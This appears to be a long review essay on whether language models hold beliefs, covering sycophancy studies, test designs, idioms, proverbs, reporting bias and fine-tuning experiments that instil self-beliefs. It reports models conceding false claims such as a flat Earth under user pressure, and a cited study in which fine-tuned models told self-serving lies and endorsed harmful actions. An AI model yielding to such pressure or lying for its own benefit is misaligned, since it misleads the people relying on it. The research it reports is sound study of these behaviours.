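People usually keep their most basic beliefs even when they lose an argument about them. Sokol and colleagues tested whether models do the same with five claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. A user opened with the opposite claim and spent 20 turns trying to change the model's mind. Some messages appealed to friendship or trust, while others argued that a model can't really know anything or used its earlier concessions against it. The researchers tested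 eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026.

Every model eventually abandoned its position, either by accepting a false claim or by declining to take a side. GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat and described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp. Several newer models resisted appeals to friendship that had worked on older ones, but not arguments about their lack of knowledge. They first agreed that their confidence only reflected their training data, and later withdrew the factual claim.

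The researchers counted a model as giving way at a given turn if it did so in at least one of five runs, so the results don't show how often it happened. They also didn't put people through the same conversations or compare these claims with less important ones. They conclude that the models didn't protect these five claims as core beliefs, but leave open whether the models have other core beliefs. They also note that a model might give way just to accommodate the user.

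Backing down when challenged is even weaker evidence that a model never held the opinion that cracking knuckles is harmful, because people who hold such opinions readily drop them when a doctor contradicts them. A better test is whether the model's other answers change too. If it concedes that the claim is a myth but still warns people about the habit in later answers, the concession was probably only politeness.

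### Testing the knuckle claim

The table shows how a model would respond if it had learned only the usage of "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis", if it also attributed the opinion to people, or if it endorsed the opinion.

| Test | Usage alone | Attribution without endorsement | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct question:** does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis? | The answer that most often follows those words | The answer that the person it is writing as would give | Yes |
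| **Paraphrase:** does popping your finger joints wear them out? | Less predictable as the wording becomes less familiar | Same as for the direct question | Yes |
| **Another language** | Whatever people usually write in that language | Depends on what the speaker is likely to think | Yes, even if few people say so in that language |
| **Indirect consequence:** a pianist pops her finger joints daily; how well will she play at seventy? | No steady effect | No effect on a neutral forecast | A worse forecast |
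| **Practical advice:** how should young violinists look after their hands? | A warning only where one is customary | No warning, or a note that parents may worry | A warning against the habit |
| **What people think:** what do parents believe about the habit, and how will they react? | A stock phrase such as "many people think" | Many believe it and will try to stop their children | No firm prediction |
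| **Pushback:** the user insists that it is a myth | Whatever usually follows, often agreement | Depends on the character, but it records the user's view | Keeps the claim unless it gets evidence |

A "yes" to the direct question fits all three columns, so a benchmark of direct questions such as TruthfulQA can't distinguish between them. Rephrasing or translating the question helps a little. Moore and colleagues, cited by Sokol and colleagues, found that models were reasonably consistent across rewordings and translations on simple factual topics, but less so on controversial ones. Such consistency makes it unlikely that a model has merely memorised sentences, but a model that only attributed the opinion could be just as consistent.

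The pianist and violinist cases distinguish endorsement from the other two, because only a model that treats the claim as true has a reason to change its forecast or advice. The prompt needs careful wording, since mentioning cracking knuckles might lead the model to predict arthritis simply because the words often occur together. Comparing the pianist with one who drums her fingers, a habit nobody blames for arthritis, would show whether the worse forecast is specific to popping joints. Researchers who train models on false facts use similar indirect tests to measure belief depth, which is how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training.

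The question about parents distinguishes attribution from usage if it goes beyond the stock phrase. A model that represents the opinion should be able to predict that a father who holds it will object when his daughter's piano teacher recommends popping her joints before lessons. How a model responds to pushback is the least useful for telling the columns apart, because it can agree with the user for reasons unrelated to the claim.

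If the model still gives the pianist a worse forecast when the wording is unfamiliar and nobody raised the subject, that pattern meets the functional definition of a belief. This holds even if, as a defender of the usage view could reply, the forecast is also just a pattern of words.

Models that deny that knuckle cracking causes arthritis need a different test, because a model that treats the claim as false and a model with no opinion would both make the same forecast for the pianist. To tell them apart, a researcher could ask for help with a plan that makes sense only if the claim is true, such as buying gloves for a school to stop the pupils popping their joints. A model that treats the claim as false should question the purchase without being asked about arthritis.

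Researchers also have to repeat each test with the model writing as different speakers, because a model writing as an anxious grandmother would match the endorsement column throughout, even if the network didn't hold the opinion. If the model still gave the worse forecast when writing letters as a rheumatologist who rejects the claim, the opinion would probably belong to the network rather than to a character.

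## Things often said but not believed, and things believed but seldom said

People who say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis usually believe it, but people say "break a leg" and many other common expressions without meaning them literally. Conversely, hardly anyone bothers to write that bananas are yellow, although almost everyone believes it. A model that treated frequent statements as common opinions would attribute opinions to people who are only using a phrase, and it would miss opinions that people find too obvious to state.

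### The two readings of an idiom

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies how models process 245 English idioms that also make sense literally. It puts each idiom into a sentence that stops just before giving a reason, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". A reader who takes this to be about dying expects "old" or "sick" next, while one who pictures a man kicking a container expects "angry" or "mad".

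To choose words for each idiom, the researchers had a larger model write two plain paraphrases, such as "die" and "kick the container" for "kick the bucket", and compared the words it predicted after each. The 20 words it most favoured after the first paraphrase became the figurative list, and the 20 it most favoured after the second became the literal list. The total probability a model gives to each list measures how strongly it favours that reading.

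The researchers next looked for the parts of the network responsible. Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward step, which processes the result at each word separately. Oh and colleagues replaced the output of one step at the idiom's words with its average over all the idiom sentences, which removes what that step contributed about the particular idiom. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, and found similar patterns in three other models.

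Removing the attention output in the second layer lowered the probability of the figurative words by 0.30 and raised that of the literal words by 0.16. This had much less effect on the plain paraphrases. Beyond the first few layers, removing either step made almost no difference. The early layers seem to supply the figurative meaning and hold back the literal one. The researchers confirmed this by copying activations from the idiom sentence into the sentence about kicking a container, which raised the probability of the figurative words by 0.17 and lowered that of the literal words by 0.29. Copying from randomly chosen parts changed almost nothing.

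But the model also kept the literal reading. The activations at the word "because" mostly carried the figurative reading to the final prediction, and a more direct route from the idiom's own words mostly carried the literal one. When the idiom followed the sentence "The vending machine ate his coins", the early layers still retrieved the figurative meaning, but more weakly, and attention in the next few layers moved the model towards the literal one.

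Oh and colleagues warn that replacing activations can put a network into states it would never reach on its own. Still, the results make it unlikely that these models read idioms literally. If anything, models may read them figuratively too often. Almeida, Bonás and Santos (2025), in *BRoverbs*, summarise a test by Mi and colleagues that placed 402 idioms in pairs of contexts, one calling for the literal reading and one for the figurative. Even the strongest of the 13 models had trouble, and the models often chose the figurative reading by default.

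A model that distinguishes the literal and idiomatic readings of "kick the bucket" knows what people mean by the phrase as well as what its words mean. That is more than knowing the situations in which people say it, though a defender of the usage view could reply that "old" and "sick" often appear near the phrase in text. The experiment can't test whether the model acquires a belief, because "kick the bucket" only means that someone died and expresses no general opinion that a model could endorse or reject.

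### Understanding a proverb and agreeing with it

Proverbs do express general claims, but most tests of them also measure only whether a model understands them. Almeida and colleagues collected 193 Brazilian proverbs, had GPT-4 draft three short stories for each, and checked the stories by hand. A model had to pick which of five proverbs matched a story and, in a second task, which story matched a proverb. For example, "What comes easy, goes easy" matches a story in which Carlos wins a lot of money gambling, spends it on parties and travel, and is in debt within months.

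All six commercial models averaged at least 95% across the two tasks, compared with 20% for guessing. Several small open models did no better than guessing. The wrong options were mostly random, which made the test easier. In *ePiC* (2021), an English test with 250 proverbs, researchers examined 64 human errors and found that 29 involved a proverb that seemed to fit the story at first glance. But even a perfect score on a harder version wouldn't show whether a model believes the proverbs, because a gambler who thinks easy money lasts as long as any other could still match Carlos to the proverb.

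Llama 2-Chat, an older chatbot, sometimes treated proverbs as facts. In examples from *Truth Forest* (2023), it answered "Rome" when asked where all roads lead, and it chose the pen when asked whether a pen or a sword is more useful in a physical fight. These are odd imitative falsehoods, because the people whose words the model repeated don't believe them literally. After the researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more truthful, it answered that roads lead to various places. Since the model could evidently produce the sensible answer too, its first answer is weak evidence that it relied on the claim about Rome for anything else.

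Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, came closer to testing endorsement. They asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and whether most people would. The statements ranged from "A ball is round" to political claims, and 709 were aphorisms. They compared the models' answers with those of 2,046 people, nearly all American, who had each answered the same two questions about 50 of the statements.

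Of the 21 people who rated the aphorism "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed with it. Claude 3 Opus disagreed but correctly predicted that most people would agree. Across all the models, a model's own opinion differed from its prediction of most people's about 10% of the time, mostly for aphorisms, which people often repeat without much commitment. Models can therefore reject a saying while predicting that most people would agree with it. The identical answers on the other 90% are harder to interpret. For a statement like "A ball is round", a model that endorsed it and a model that only reported public opinion would both answer yes to both questions.

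The same study contains a hint that some models overestimate how widely people share popular sayings. Nguyen and colleagues gave each statement a score from 0 to 100, which was high if nearly everyone gave the same answer and expected others to give it. People's scores were higher for literal statements than for figures of speech. The researchers then scored an imaginary population for each model, treating the model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of that population who would say yes. For Gemini Pro 1.0, figures of speech instead scored 3.7 points higher than literal statements. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Gemini's training text may have contained too many abstract figures of speech. Other models, such as Flan-T5-XXL, closely followed the human pattern, so the mistake isn't an inevitable result of learning from text.

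Agreement with single proverbs also doesn't show how much proverbs conflict with one another. Lejarraga, Wulff and Hertwig (2026) measured this in *Proverbs As A Window On Collective Prescriptions*. They collected 49,528 proverbs from seven dictionaries and used Gemma 3 27B to rate which side each one takes on nine questions, such as whether to be cautious or take risks. Two research assistants rated 500 of the proverbs as a check. Proverbs mostly favour honesty, kindness and caution, though "Fortune favors the bold" contradicts "Look before you leap". They split much more evenly on whether to go your own way or comply with others, which scored about 0.65 on a scale from 0 (all the advice points one way) to 1 (an even split).

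Gemma's ratings describe what the proverbs recommend, not whether the model agrees with them. There seems to be no published study of whether models agree with both proverbs in a conflicting pair and whether their advice fits their answers. Researchers could ask a model, in separate conversations, whether it agrees with "many hands make light work" and "too many cooks spoil the broth", and whether most people do. Agreeing with both wouldn't be a contradiction, so they would also ask about a plain general claim, such as that larger teams finish sooner, and pose a practical question that mentions neither proverb, such as how many people should write a report due on Friday. If quoting a proverb changed the model's stated agreement but not its advice, the model would probably have learned when to say the proverb without adopting the claim. Researchers could also use invented sayings, such as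 "many hands spoil the work", to test whether the model agrees with anything that sounds like a proverb.

### What people leave unsaid

Many beliefs are seldom stated because speakers who follow Grice's maxims have little reason to say what everyone already knows. Writers therefore tend to mention the unusual and leave the obvious unsaid. This is called reporting bias. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme measured it in 2013 by counting phrases in large collections of text. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) report in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books.

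Suppose writers mention 1,000 bananas, of which 900 are yellow and 100 are green. Suppose also that they name the colour of a yellow banana 1% of the time, because readers will assume it, and the colour of a green one 40% of the time. The text then contains 9 yellow bananas and 40 green ones. Green accounts for 82% of the colours named but only 10% of the bananas, so a model that only counted phrases would treat green as the usual colour. A reader who knew how often writers name each colour could recover the original counts by dividing 9 by 0.01 and 40 by 0.4.

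Opinions can go unstated for the same reason. Few people write that it hurts to be hit, or that they shouldn't eat a stranger's sandwich, because they expect every reader to agree. Someone who disagreed would have much more reason to write about it.

Paik and colleagues tested whether models inherit the bias. They asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. They then had three families of language models (GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT) complete sentences such as "Most bananas are". The models' answers were closer to the colours named in text than to human judgement. The problem was worst for the 198 objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, whose colour writers seldom mention. For these, choosing the colour that most often appears before the object's name in Google's books was right 43.9% of the time, while the best language model was right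 42.9% of the time.

Within a year, larger models gave different results. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with models of up to 540 billion parameters, hundreds of times larger than those in the earlier study. They used the prompt "It is known that most bananas have the color", either alone or after five examples with answers. The table shows how often the models chose the right colour for objects with one typical colour.

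| Source of the answer | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts in Google's books | 43.9% | – |
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 44.4% | 73.2% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 53.0% | 80.8% |
| Largest GPT-3 | 71.2% | 82.3% |

Larger PaLM models also gave answers that were closer to human judgements and slightly further from the phrase counts. Liu and colleagues examined ten errors the largest PaLM model made on these objects and found only one clear mistake, calling picnic baskets red. The other nine came from ambiguous questions or the way the dataset was built.

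The second column matters as much as the first, because a low score on a bare prompt can reflect how the model interpreted the question rather than what it had learned. Five examples raised the largest PaLM model's score by almost 28 percentage points, though they can't have taught it the colours of nearly 200 objects. The model had already learned most of these colours, and the examples showed it what kind of answer to give.

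Liu and colleagues don't establish how the models learned the colours. The models may have learned them from longer passages that counts of two or three words miss, such as a description of fruit ripening. Or they may have learned how people use words like "most", so that a prompt about most bananas makes them discount the exceptions. A model could also learn that writers tend to name a colour when it is unexpected, in which case "green banana" would itself be evidence that bananas are usually some other colour, much as "talking dog" suggests to a reader that dogs don't usually talk.

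These scores describe models from 2022 and earlier. Current models that also train on images would reveal less about what text alone can teach.

Like language models, people blind from birth learn the colours of things largely from what others say. In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow, but that the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. The blind adults had learned why things have the colours they do more reliably than they had learned the particular colours. A test of object colours may therefore underestimate what someone can learn from language.

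Models also pick up facts that almost nobody has reason to state, such as that laptops can't buy teachers. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compared the probabilities that models gave to pairs of sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". It tested five models, released between 2018 and 2023 and used without fine-tuning, on 1,215 sentence pairs from three datasets. The models almost always gave a higher probability to the possible event than to the impossible one. They were less consistent when both events were possible but one was unlikely, as with "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

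Reporting bias might explain part of this difference. Nobody reports a laptop buying a teacher, because it never happens, but a boy tutoring his nanny is unusual enough to report. The models' preferences also held up well when the researchers changed sentences from active to passive, but less well when they replaced words with synonyms. The probabilities therefore reflect the wording as well as the plausibility of the event.

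### Why the probability of a phrase is not a degree of belief

Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that a model's probability for a phrase should not be treated as its confidence that the phrase is true. They use the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Three reasonable requests to a model about this coin should produce three different numbers.

Suppose a model is given three requests about a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The first is to continue a story in which someone tosses the coin. A model that imitates writers well will give "heads" the probability with which writers choose that word, perhaps 0.8 if they favour heads. Gupta and colleagues (2025), cited by Wagner and Abend, found that models lean towards heads even when the prompt says that the coin is fair. The second request is to predict the next toss. Saying "heads" every time gives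 the most correct predictions, so the ideal probability of the word is 1. The third is to state the chance of heads, and the right answer is "60%". Only this third answer states the strength of a belief, and it does so in the words the model writes, not in the probability of those words.

Even the first number would match the coin if writers reported every toss accurately. Wagner and Abend say that when a speaker hasn't seen the outcome, this kind of match requires her to estimate the chances correctly and choose her words in proportion to that estimate. People seldom choose their words this way. Someone who thinks that rain is 70% likely doesn't say "it will rain" on seven occasions out of ten and "it won't" on three.

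The probability a model gives to a common expression may not show whether it has acquired the belief behind it. Suppose a model gives "arthritis" a probability of 0.9 after the words "cracking your knuckles causes". Those words appear in parents' warnings, but also in articles that begin "It is a myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis". Both raise the probability of "arthritis", although their writers disagree about the facts. The model might instead split its probability between "arthritis" and "joint damage", which would lower the probability of "arthritis" without making the model less sure that the habit is harmful.

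The share of people who believe a claim is not a degree of belief in it. Wagner and Abend cite a 2022 survey in which about 80% of American adults said that the Earth is round, 10% that it is flat, and 10% that they weren't sure. A model whose answers matched those shares would give one user in ten the fully confident answer that the Earth is flat. Wagner and Abend would prefer answers that describe the disagreement and state what the evidence supports.

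If they are right, some of the measurements described above should be interpreted cautiously. Hofweber and colleagues' formula for credence compares the probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing. A model that treats a claim as 60% likely and aims to give the best answer should agree almost every time, so the formula would give a credence close to 1 rather than 0.6. The same problem affects Nguyen and colleagues' imaginary populations. Many of the models they tested gave "yes" a probability near 0 or 1 where people were divided. The researchers attribute this partly to fine-tuning that rewards a single preferred answer, and acknowledge having no theoretical reason to equate a model's probability with a share of the public.

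Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability. They concede that stated probabilities are often inaccurate, but cite evidence that these are more accurate than the probabilities the model assigns to words. But a stated probability is still text, and the model could have learned what figure people usually give. One way to check is to compare the stated probability with the model's decisions, as Smolin and Wilder did.

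Phrase probabilities are still useful for comparing closely matched sentences. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so word frequency cancels out and can't explain why models assign the first a higher probability. The entailment score relies on a similar cancellation. Such comparisons can show that a model distinguishes two claims, but to convert the size of the difference into a degree of belief, we would need to know how often people who hold each opinion say so.

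## An experiment on training with first-person remarks

A driver who misses a turning and says "Typical, I always get it wrong" may or may not have a low opinion of his own competence. A model trained on hundreds of remarks like his might just produce more of them, or it might also start answering other questions as a person with that low opinion would. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a directly relevant experiment on ten models in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*.

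### Core beliefs and automatic thoughts

Their predictions come from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. In it, people hold a few core beliefs about themselves, such as that they are worthless, unlovable or incapable. These beliefs affect what they notice, how they explain events and what they do. When something happens, a core belief gives rise to automatic thoughts, which are quick reactions that precede any reasoning. Intermediate beliefs, which are rules and assumptions, connect the two. *Measuring Cognitive Errors Using the Cognitive Distortions Scale (CDS)* gives the example of a man whose friend doesn't answer his greeting. His automatic thought is "she doesn't care about me". His core belief may be "I am unlovable", and his intermediate belief may be that if he lets his friends down, they will stop caring about him.

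Therapists infer a patient's core beliefs from the patient's automatic thoughts. The psychologist Judith Beck describes a patient called Joe, who had made only half-hearted attempts to find a job and avoided anything that might distress him. His therapist listed the automatic thoughts he had when he felt distressed or avoided something. Together, the thoughts made it clear that he had strong core beliefs of helplessness, though any one of them would have been much weaker evidence.

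Psychologists dispute parts of the theory. *A non-linear dynamical approach to belief revision in cognitive behavioral therapy* expresses doubt that anybody has ever held an intermediate belief. *How mood shapes belief updating bias in depression* notes that the themes of depressive beliefs often overlap, which makes them hard to tell apart. This overlap matters because Wu and colleagues claim that a model can acquire one negative belief rather than negative beliefs in general.

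They consider three things a model could learn from the reactions of someone who thinks he is incapable. If it learns only their wording, its answers to other kinds of questions should change in no particular direction. If it picks up a gloomy tone, it should choose answers expressing worthlessness or unlovability as readily as those expressing incapability. If it acquires the belief, answers expressing incapability should become more common by a larger margin than other gloomy answers.

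Defenders of the usage view don't have to accept the prediction about wording. People who say "I always get it wrong" may also say that they only passed because the exam was easy. A model that had learned which remarks the same people make could produce one after training on the other. The experiment is therefore a better test of a narrow usage view, on which a model learns particular sentences, than of a broad one.

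### How the researchers trained and tested the models

Wu and colleagues paired 173 everyday situations, which a psychiatrist had adapted from clinical cases, with questions that ask for an immediate reaction, such as "What went through your mind?" For each pair, GPT-4o wrote one short reply as someone who held each of six beliefs about themselves: worthless, unlovable, incapable, and their opposites worthy, lovable and capable. It also wrote an emotionally neutral reply. This gave 343 replies for each belief (342 for lovable). The situations and questions were the same for all six beliefs, and words that name a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

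The researchers then fine-tuned ten chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each belief, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that changes how a model behaves without changing its original parameters. This let them compare six versions of each model that differed only in the belief behind the training replies. During training and in the main test, they gave the model an instruction saying that it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor.

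The test was a 96-item inventory written by clinicians. Each item describes a situation, asks a question about it and offers six replies, one for each belief. The inventory has twelve items for each of eight kinds of question, and only one kind asks for an immediate thought, as the training questions did. The main analysis uses five of the others, which ask respondents to describe themselves, state a rule they live by, say what they would do, say what they would notice or remember, or explain why something happened. The researchers left out the other two kinds, about feelings and about contrary evidence, because some training questions resembled them.

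Nine clinicians who didn't know the intended answers matched 79.5% of the replies to the right belief; guessing would have matched 16.7%. They hardly ever confused a belief with its opposite but often confused two beliefs on different subjects, such as being worthless and being unlovable.

The researchers also gave a shorter Chinese version to 515 adults. Those whose answers to a standard questionnaire suggested depression chose a negative reply 36.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for everyone else. But when people chose a negative belief for one kind of question, they were scarcely more likely to choose the same belief for another kind than a different negative one. These adults therefore showed little of the separation that the researchers were looking for in models. That may be because few of them were depressed, or because people rarely hold one such belief on its own.

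A model doesn't write anything in this test. The researchers compute a score for each of the six replies and count the highest as the model's choice:

score = (1/n) Σ log p(rₜ | c, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

Here c is the conversation so far, rₜ is the token at position t in the reply, and n is the number of tokens in the reply. The score is the log-likelihood of the reply divided by its length. For example, a ten-token reply with a log-likelihood of −20 scores −2, and a fifteen-token reply with a log-likelihood of −27 scores −1.8. The longer reply scores higher even though it is less probable as a whole.

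### How far the answers moved

In all ten models, training on immediate reactions made the trained belief more common in answers to the other five kinds of question. The average rise was between 14.4 and 23.9 percentage points, depending on the model. The rise was largest for self-descriptions and rules, at 19 to 32 points, and ranged from 8 to 24 points for the other three kinds. Before training, the models chose each belief 16.7% of the time on average, so afterward they chose the trained belief between 31% and 41% of the time, which is still less than half.

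Many of those other choices had the same valence, positive or negative, as the trained belief. The trained belief made up 46% to 52% of the choices with that valence, compared with the 33% expected if training had only shifted the model's choices toward that valence.

After training, 77% of the choices made by one version of Llama 3.1 8B had the trained valence. Spread evenly over three beliefs, that would give each about 25.6%, or 8.9 points more than before training. Mood could therefore explain about 8.9 points of the actual 23.1-point rise. By the same calculation, it would account for a little over a third of the rise in both Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B.

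The exception to the pattern was models trained on the reactions of people who think they are unlovable. They chose replies expressing worthlessness 13.7 points more often, but replies expressing unlovability only 9.5 points more often. The clinicians also confused these two beliefs more often than any other pair of negative beliefs.

### Neutral replies, resemblance and subject matter

Wu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on any short personal replies would have the same effect. They trained three of the models on the neutral replies and compared the results with those from training on each belief. Training on a belief always made the models choose that belief more often than neutral training did. Neutral training made the models choose worthy replies 14 to 24 points more often, but training on worthy replies raised that rate by a further 5 to 17 points.

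The results could also have come from overlap between the inventory and the training text. None of the inventory's 576 replies appeared in the training text word for word, and 1.7% shared a run of five words with it. Items did shift more when their matching replies resembled the training text more closely than the other replies did. In Llama 3.1 8B, the third of the items with the largest difference in resemblance shifted by 39 points, while the third with the smallest shifted by 15. But resemblance accounted for less than 7% of the variation between items, and removing the most similar material changed the results by at most 2.2 points in the six models checked.

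The researchers also tested whether the shift depended on sentences that nearly stated the belief. Two other language models rated how easily a reader could infer the belief from each sentence. Llama 3.1 8B shifted by 17.4 points when trained only on the harder half of the sentences, and by 21.7 points when trained only on the easier half.

Subject matter is harder to rule out as an explanation. Wu and colleagues measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much training changed the probability of each reply relative to the other five. Replies that expressed the trained belief gained 0.36 more than other replies of the same valence, but replies that expressed the opposite belief also gained 0.17 more than other replies of their own valence. So a model trained on "incapable" became more likely to choose "capable" relative to other cheerful replies. A tendency to talk about competence would have this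 effect, but a belief that one is incompetent shouldn't.

If that tendency helps both replies equally, it accounts for almost half of the trained belief's advantage over its neighbours. The rest must come from something that combines the subject with the valence, as a belief does. The advantage also remained when the researchers controlled for how closely each reply resembled the training text, but the estimate became much less precise, and they describe this analysis as exploratory.

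Other experiments show that fine-tuning can have wide effects rather than specific ones. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on answers to questionnaires about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). The models then scored higher on a questionnaire that shared no items with the training material, and told more lies that benefited themselves. Those trained on all three traits together endorsed harmful actions in 44.3% of dilemmas where neither moral rules nor the consequences justified the harm, up from 22.3% before training.

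Yet every version scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait it was trained on. Compared with the untrained models, every version's score rose most on psychopathy. This pattern is close to what Wu and colleagues predict for a register, and it makes their more specific result more informative.

### The same sentences in four settings

In the main experiment, the model learned the reactions as its own replies. Wu and colleagues also presented the same sentences as the thoughts of a man called Sam, as entries in the model's own thought record (a diary that therapists ask patients to keep), and as examples on a therapy worksheet. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the trained belief rose in answers to the five other kinds of question.

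| Presentation | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Sam's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Worksheet examples | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The models learned to predict the sentences about equally well in all four settings, so the differences in effect don't come from how well they learned the text. In Qwen3 8B, the worksheet was the easiest to learn and had the smallest effect. The effects differed even though the sentences were the same, which counts against the narrow usage view. But the settings also differed in format, and the thought record had less effect than Sam's thoughts even though it was in the first person. Wu and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on whether the model produces the reactions as its own replies, rather than on whether they contain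 the word "I".

If a model trained on Sam's thoughts had only kept track of who believes what, its answers about Sam should have changed, but not its answers about itself. To test this, the researchers rewrote the inventory to ask about Sam and about Jordan, a man who never appeared in training. Models trained on Sam's thoughts shifted their answers slightly more for Sam, and models trained on their own replies shifted theirs slightly more for themselves. But within each setting, the shifts for the model, Sam and Jordan differed by at most 2.4 points.

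This result fits none of the three accounts of what the models learned well. If the models had attributed the remarks cleanly, they would have kept Sam's opinion of himself separate from everyone else's. If they had acquired a belief about themselves, it would not have extended to other people either, since someone who thinks he is incapable doesn't usually think the same of everyone he hears about. The models seem to have acquired something more general, such as an expectation that people in these situations will turn out to be incapable.

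### Saying "I don't know"

The most striking results come from tasks unrelated to the inventory. Wu and colleagues took 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and added the option "I don't know". They predicted that models trained on incapable replies would favour this option more than models trained on capable ones. To avoid measuring a loss of knowledge, they restricted the comparison to questions that both versions answered correctly without that option. The table shows the average probability that each version gave to "I don't know" on those questions.

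| Model | Trained on "incapable" | Trained on "capable" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first run | 9.8% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second run | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, third run | 12.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.3% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% |

The "incapable" versions assigned the option 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the other trained versions did, although the probability was still fairly low. Because this compares two trained versions, it doesn't show how much training changed either one from the original model.

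Copied wording is unlikely to explain the result. The phrase "I don't know" occurred in only 4 of the 343 incapable replies and in 5 of the worthless ones, yet the worthless replies had a smaller effect on this task in every set of models. Only three of the training situations concerned knowing something or taking a test. A gloomy tone doesn't explain the result well either, because the other two negative beliefs had much smaller effects in Llama and Qwen. The contrast was weaker in Gemma, where the gap between negative and positive training across all the questions was 11.9 points for competence, 7.4 for worth and 6.2 for being lovable.

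A second prediction also held in every set. In 30 situations where the speaker needed something, such as rest or fair treatment, models trained on worthless replies were less likely to state the need than models trained on worthy ones. The difference was 12.5 to 15.3 points in Llama and Qwen and 6.9 in Gemma. The other pairs of beliefs again had smaller effects.

The theory did less well on other measures. The researchers ran 17 measures and named in advance the pair of beliefs that should affect most of them. On several, such as stated confidence and giving up on hard problems, all the negative beliefs pushed in the same direction, as we would expect if the models had learned a register. Beliefs about being lovable had no clear effect of their own. Conformity to a user's wrong answer didn't change, and in a negotiation task the models with positive beliefs accepted bad deals more often,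 the opposite of the prediction. The results on "I don't know" and on stating a need were the strongest of these mixed results, and they are still good evidence because both effects appeared in all five sets of models.

### What the likeliest reply measures

The inventory score is itself a measure of wording, because the reply counted as the model's answer is the one with the highest probability for its length. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, explain why this can mislead. Asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, a model may give most of its probability to "bathtub". If the only sensible option on the list is "whirlpool bath", that option can lose to a worse one that is a more common phrase. They correct for this by taking the reply's log-likelihood after the question and subtracting its log-likelihood after a neutral opening, which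 leaves the amount that the question adds. This raised the largest GPT-3's score on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered the score on some other tests.

Wu and colleagues tried a similar correction on Llama 3.1 8B, using the prompt "Say something." Suppose, for example, that before training the reply "I knew I'd mess it up" scores −2.0 after a story about a failed exam and −3.0 after "Say something." After training, it scores −1.2 and −2.2. Its score after the story has risen by 0.8, but it is still only 1.0 higher than its score after "Say something." Training has made the remark more likely in general, but no more specific to someone who has failed an exam.

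With this correction, the shift fell from over 20 points to 6.1. Among choices with the same valence as the trained belief, that belief's share fell to 35.9%, barely above the 33.3% expected by chance. Most of the effect, including nearly all of its specificity, therefore came from the model becoming more likely to say certain things in any situation.

That doesn't settle whether the model has a belief. A man convinced of his own incompetence might well bring it up when merely asked to say something, so subtracting that tendency would remove part of what we wanted to measure. But in Beck's theory events activate core beliefs, so a failed exam should bring out a belief in one's incompetence more strongly than a snub from a friend. Wu and colleagues found no such pattern, and there was even a slight tendency the other way. They accept that the instilled belief was largely independent of the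 situation.

The usage view also has a difficulty. Training made sentences more likely that weren't in the training text. To say what those sentences had in common, a defender would need a category such as "things that a person who thinks he is incapable would say", and a model that has learned that category has already learned a good deal about the opinion.

Rating scales gave weaker results than the inventory. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B standard questionnaires on self-esteem, loneliness, self-efficacy and neuroticism, and measured the probability of each rating. Negative training made the scores worse, but the scale that matched the trained belief changed the most in only one of the three pairs of beliefs for Qwen and in none for Llama. The researchers later added a method based on log-likelihood, which gave the expected result for two of the three pairs in both models.

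Such disagreements are common. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compared five ways of measuring a model's answer, including ratings and freely written replies, and found that the choice of method affects the results. Wu and colleagues also cite *The Personality Illusion* (2025) as evidence that models' self-reports can differ from their behavior. The ratings therefore don't refute the claim, but they show that the separation between beliefs depends partly on how one measures it.

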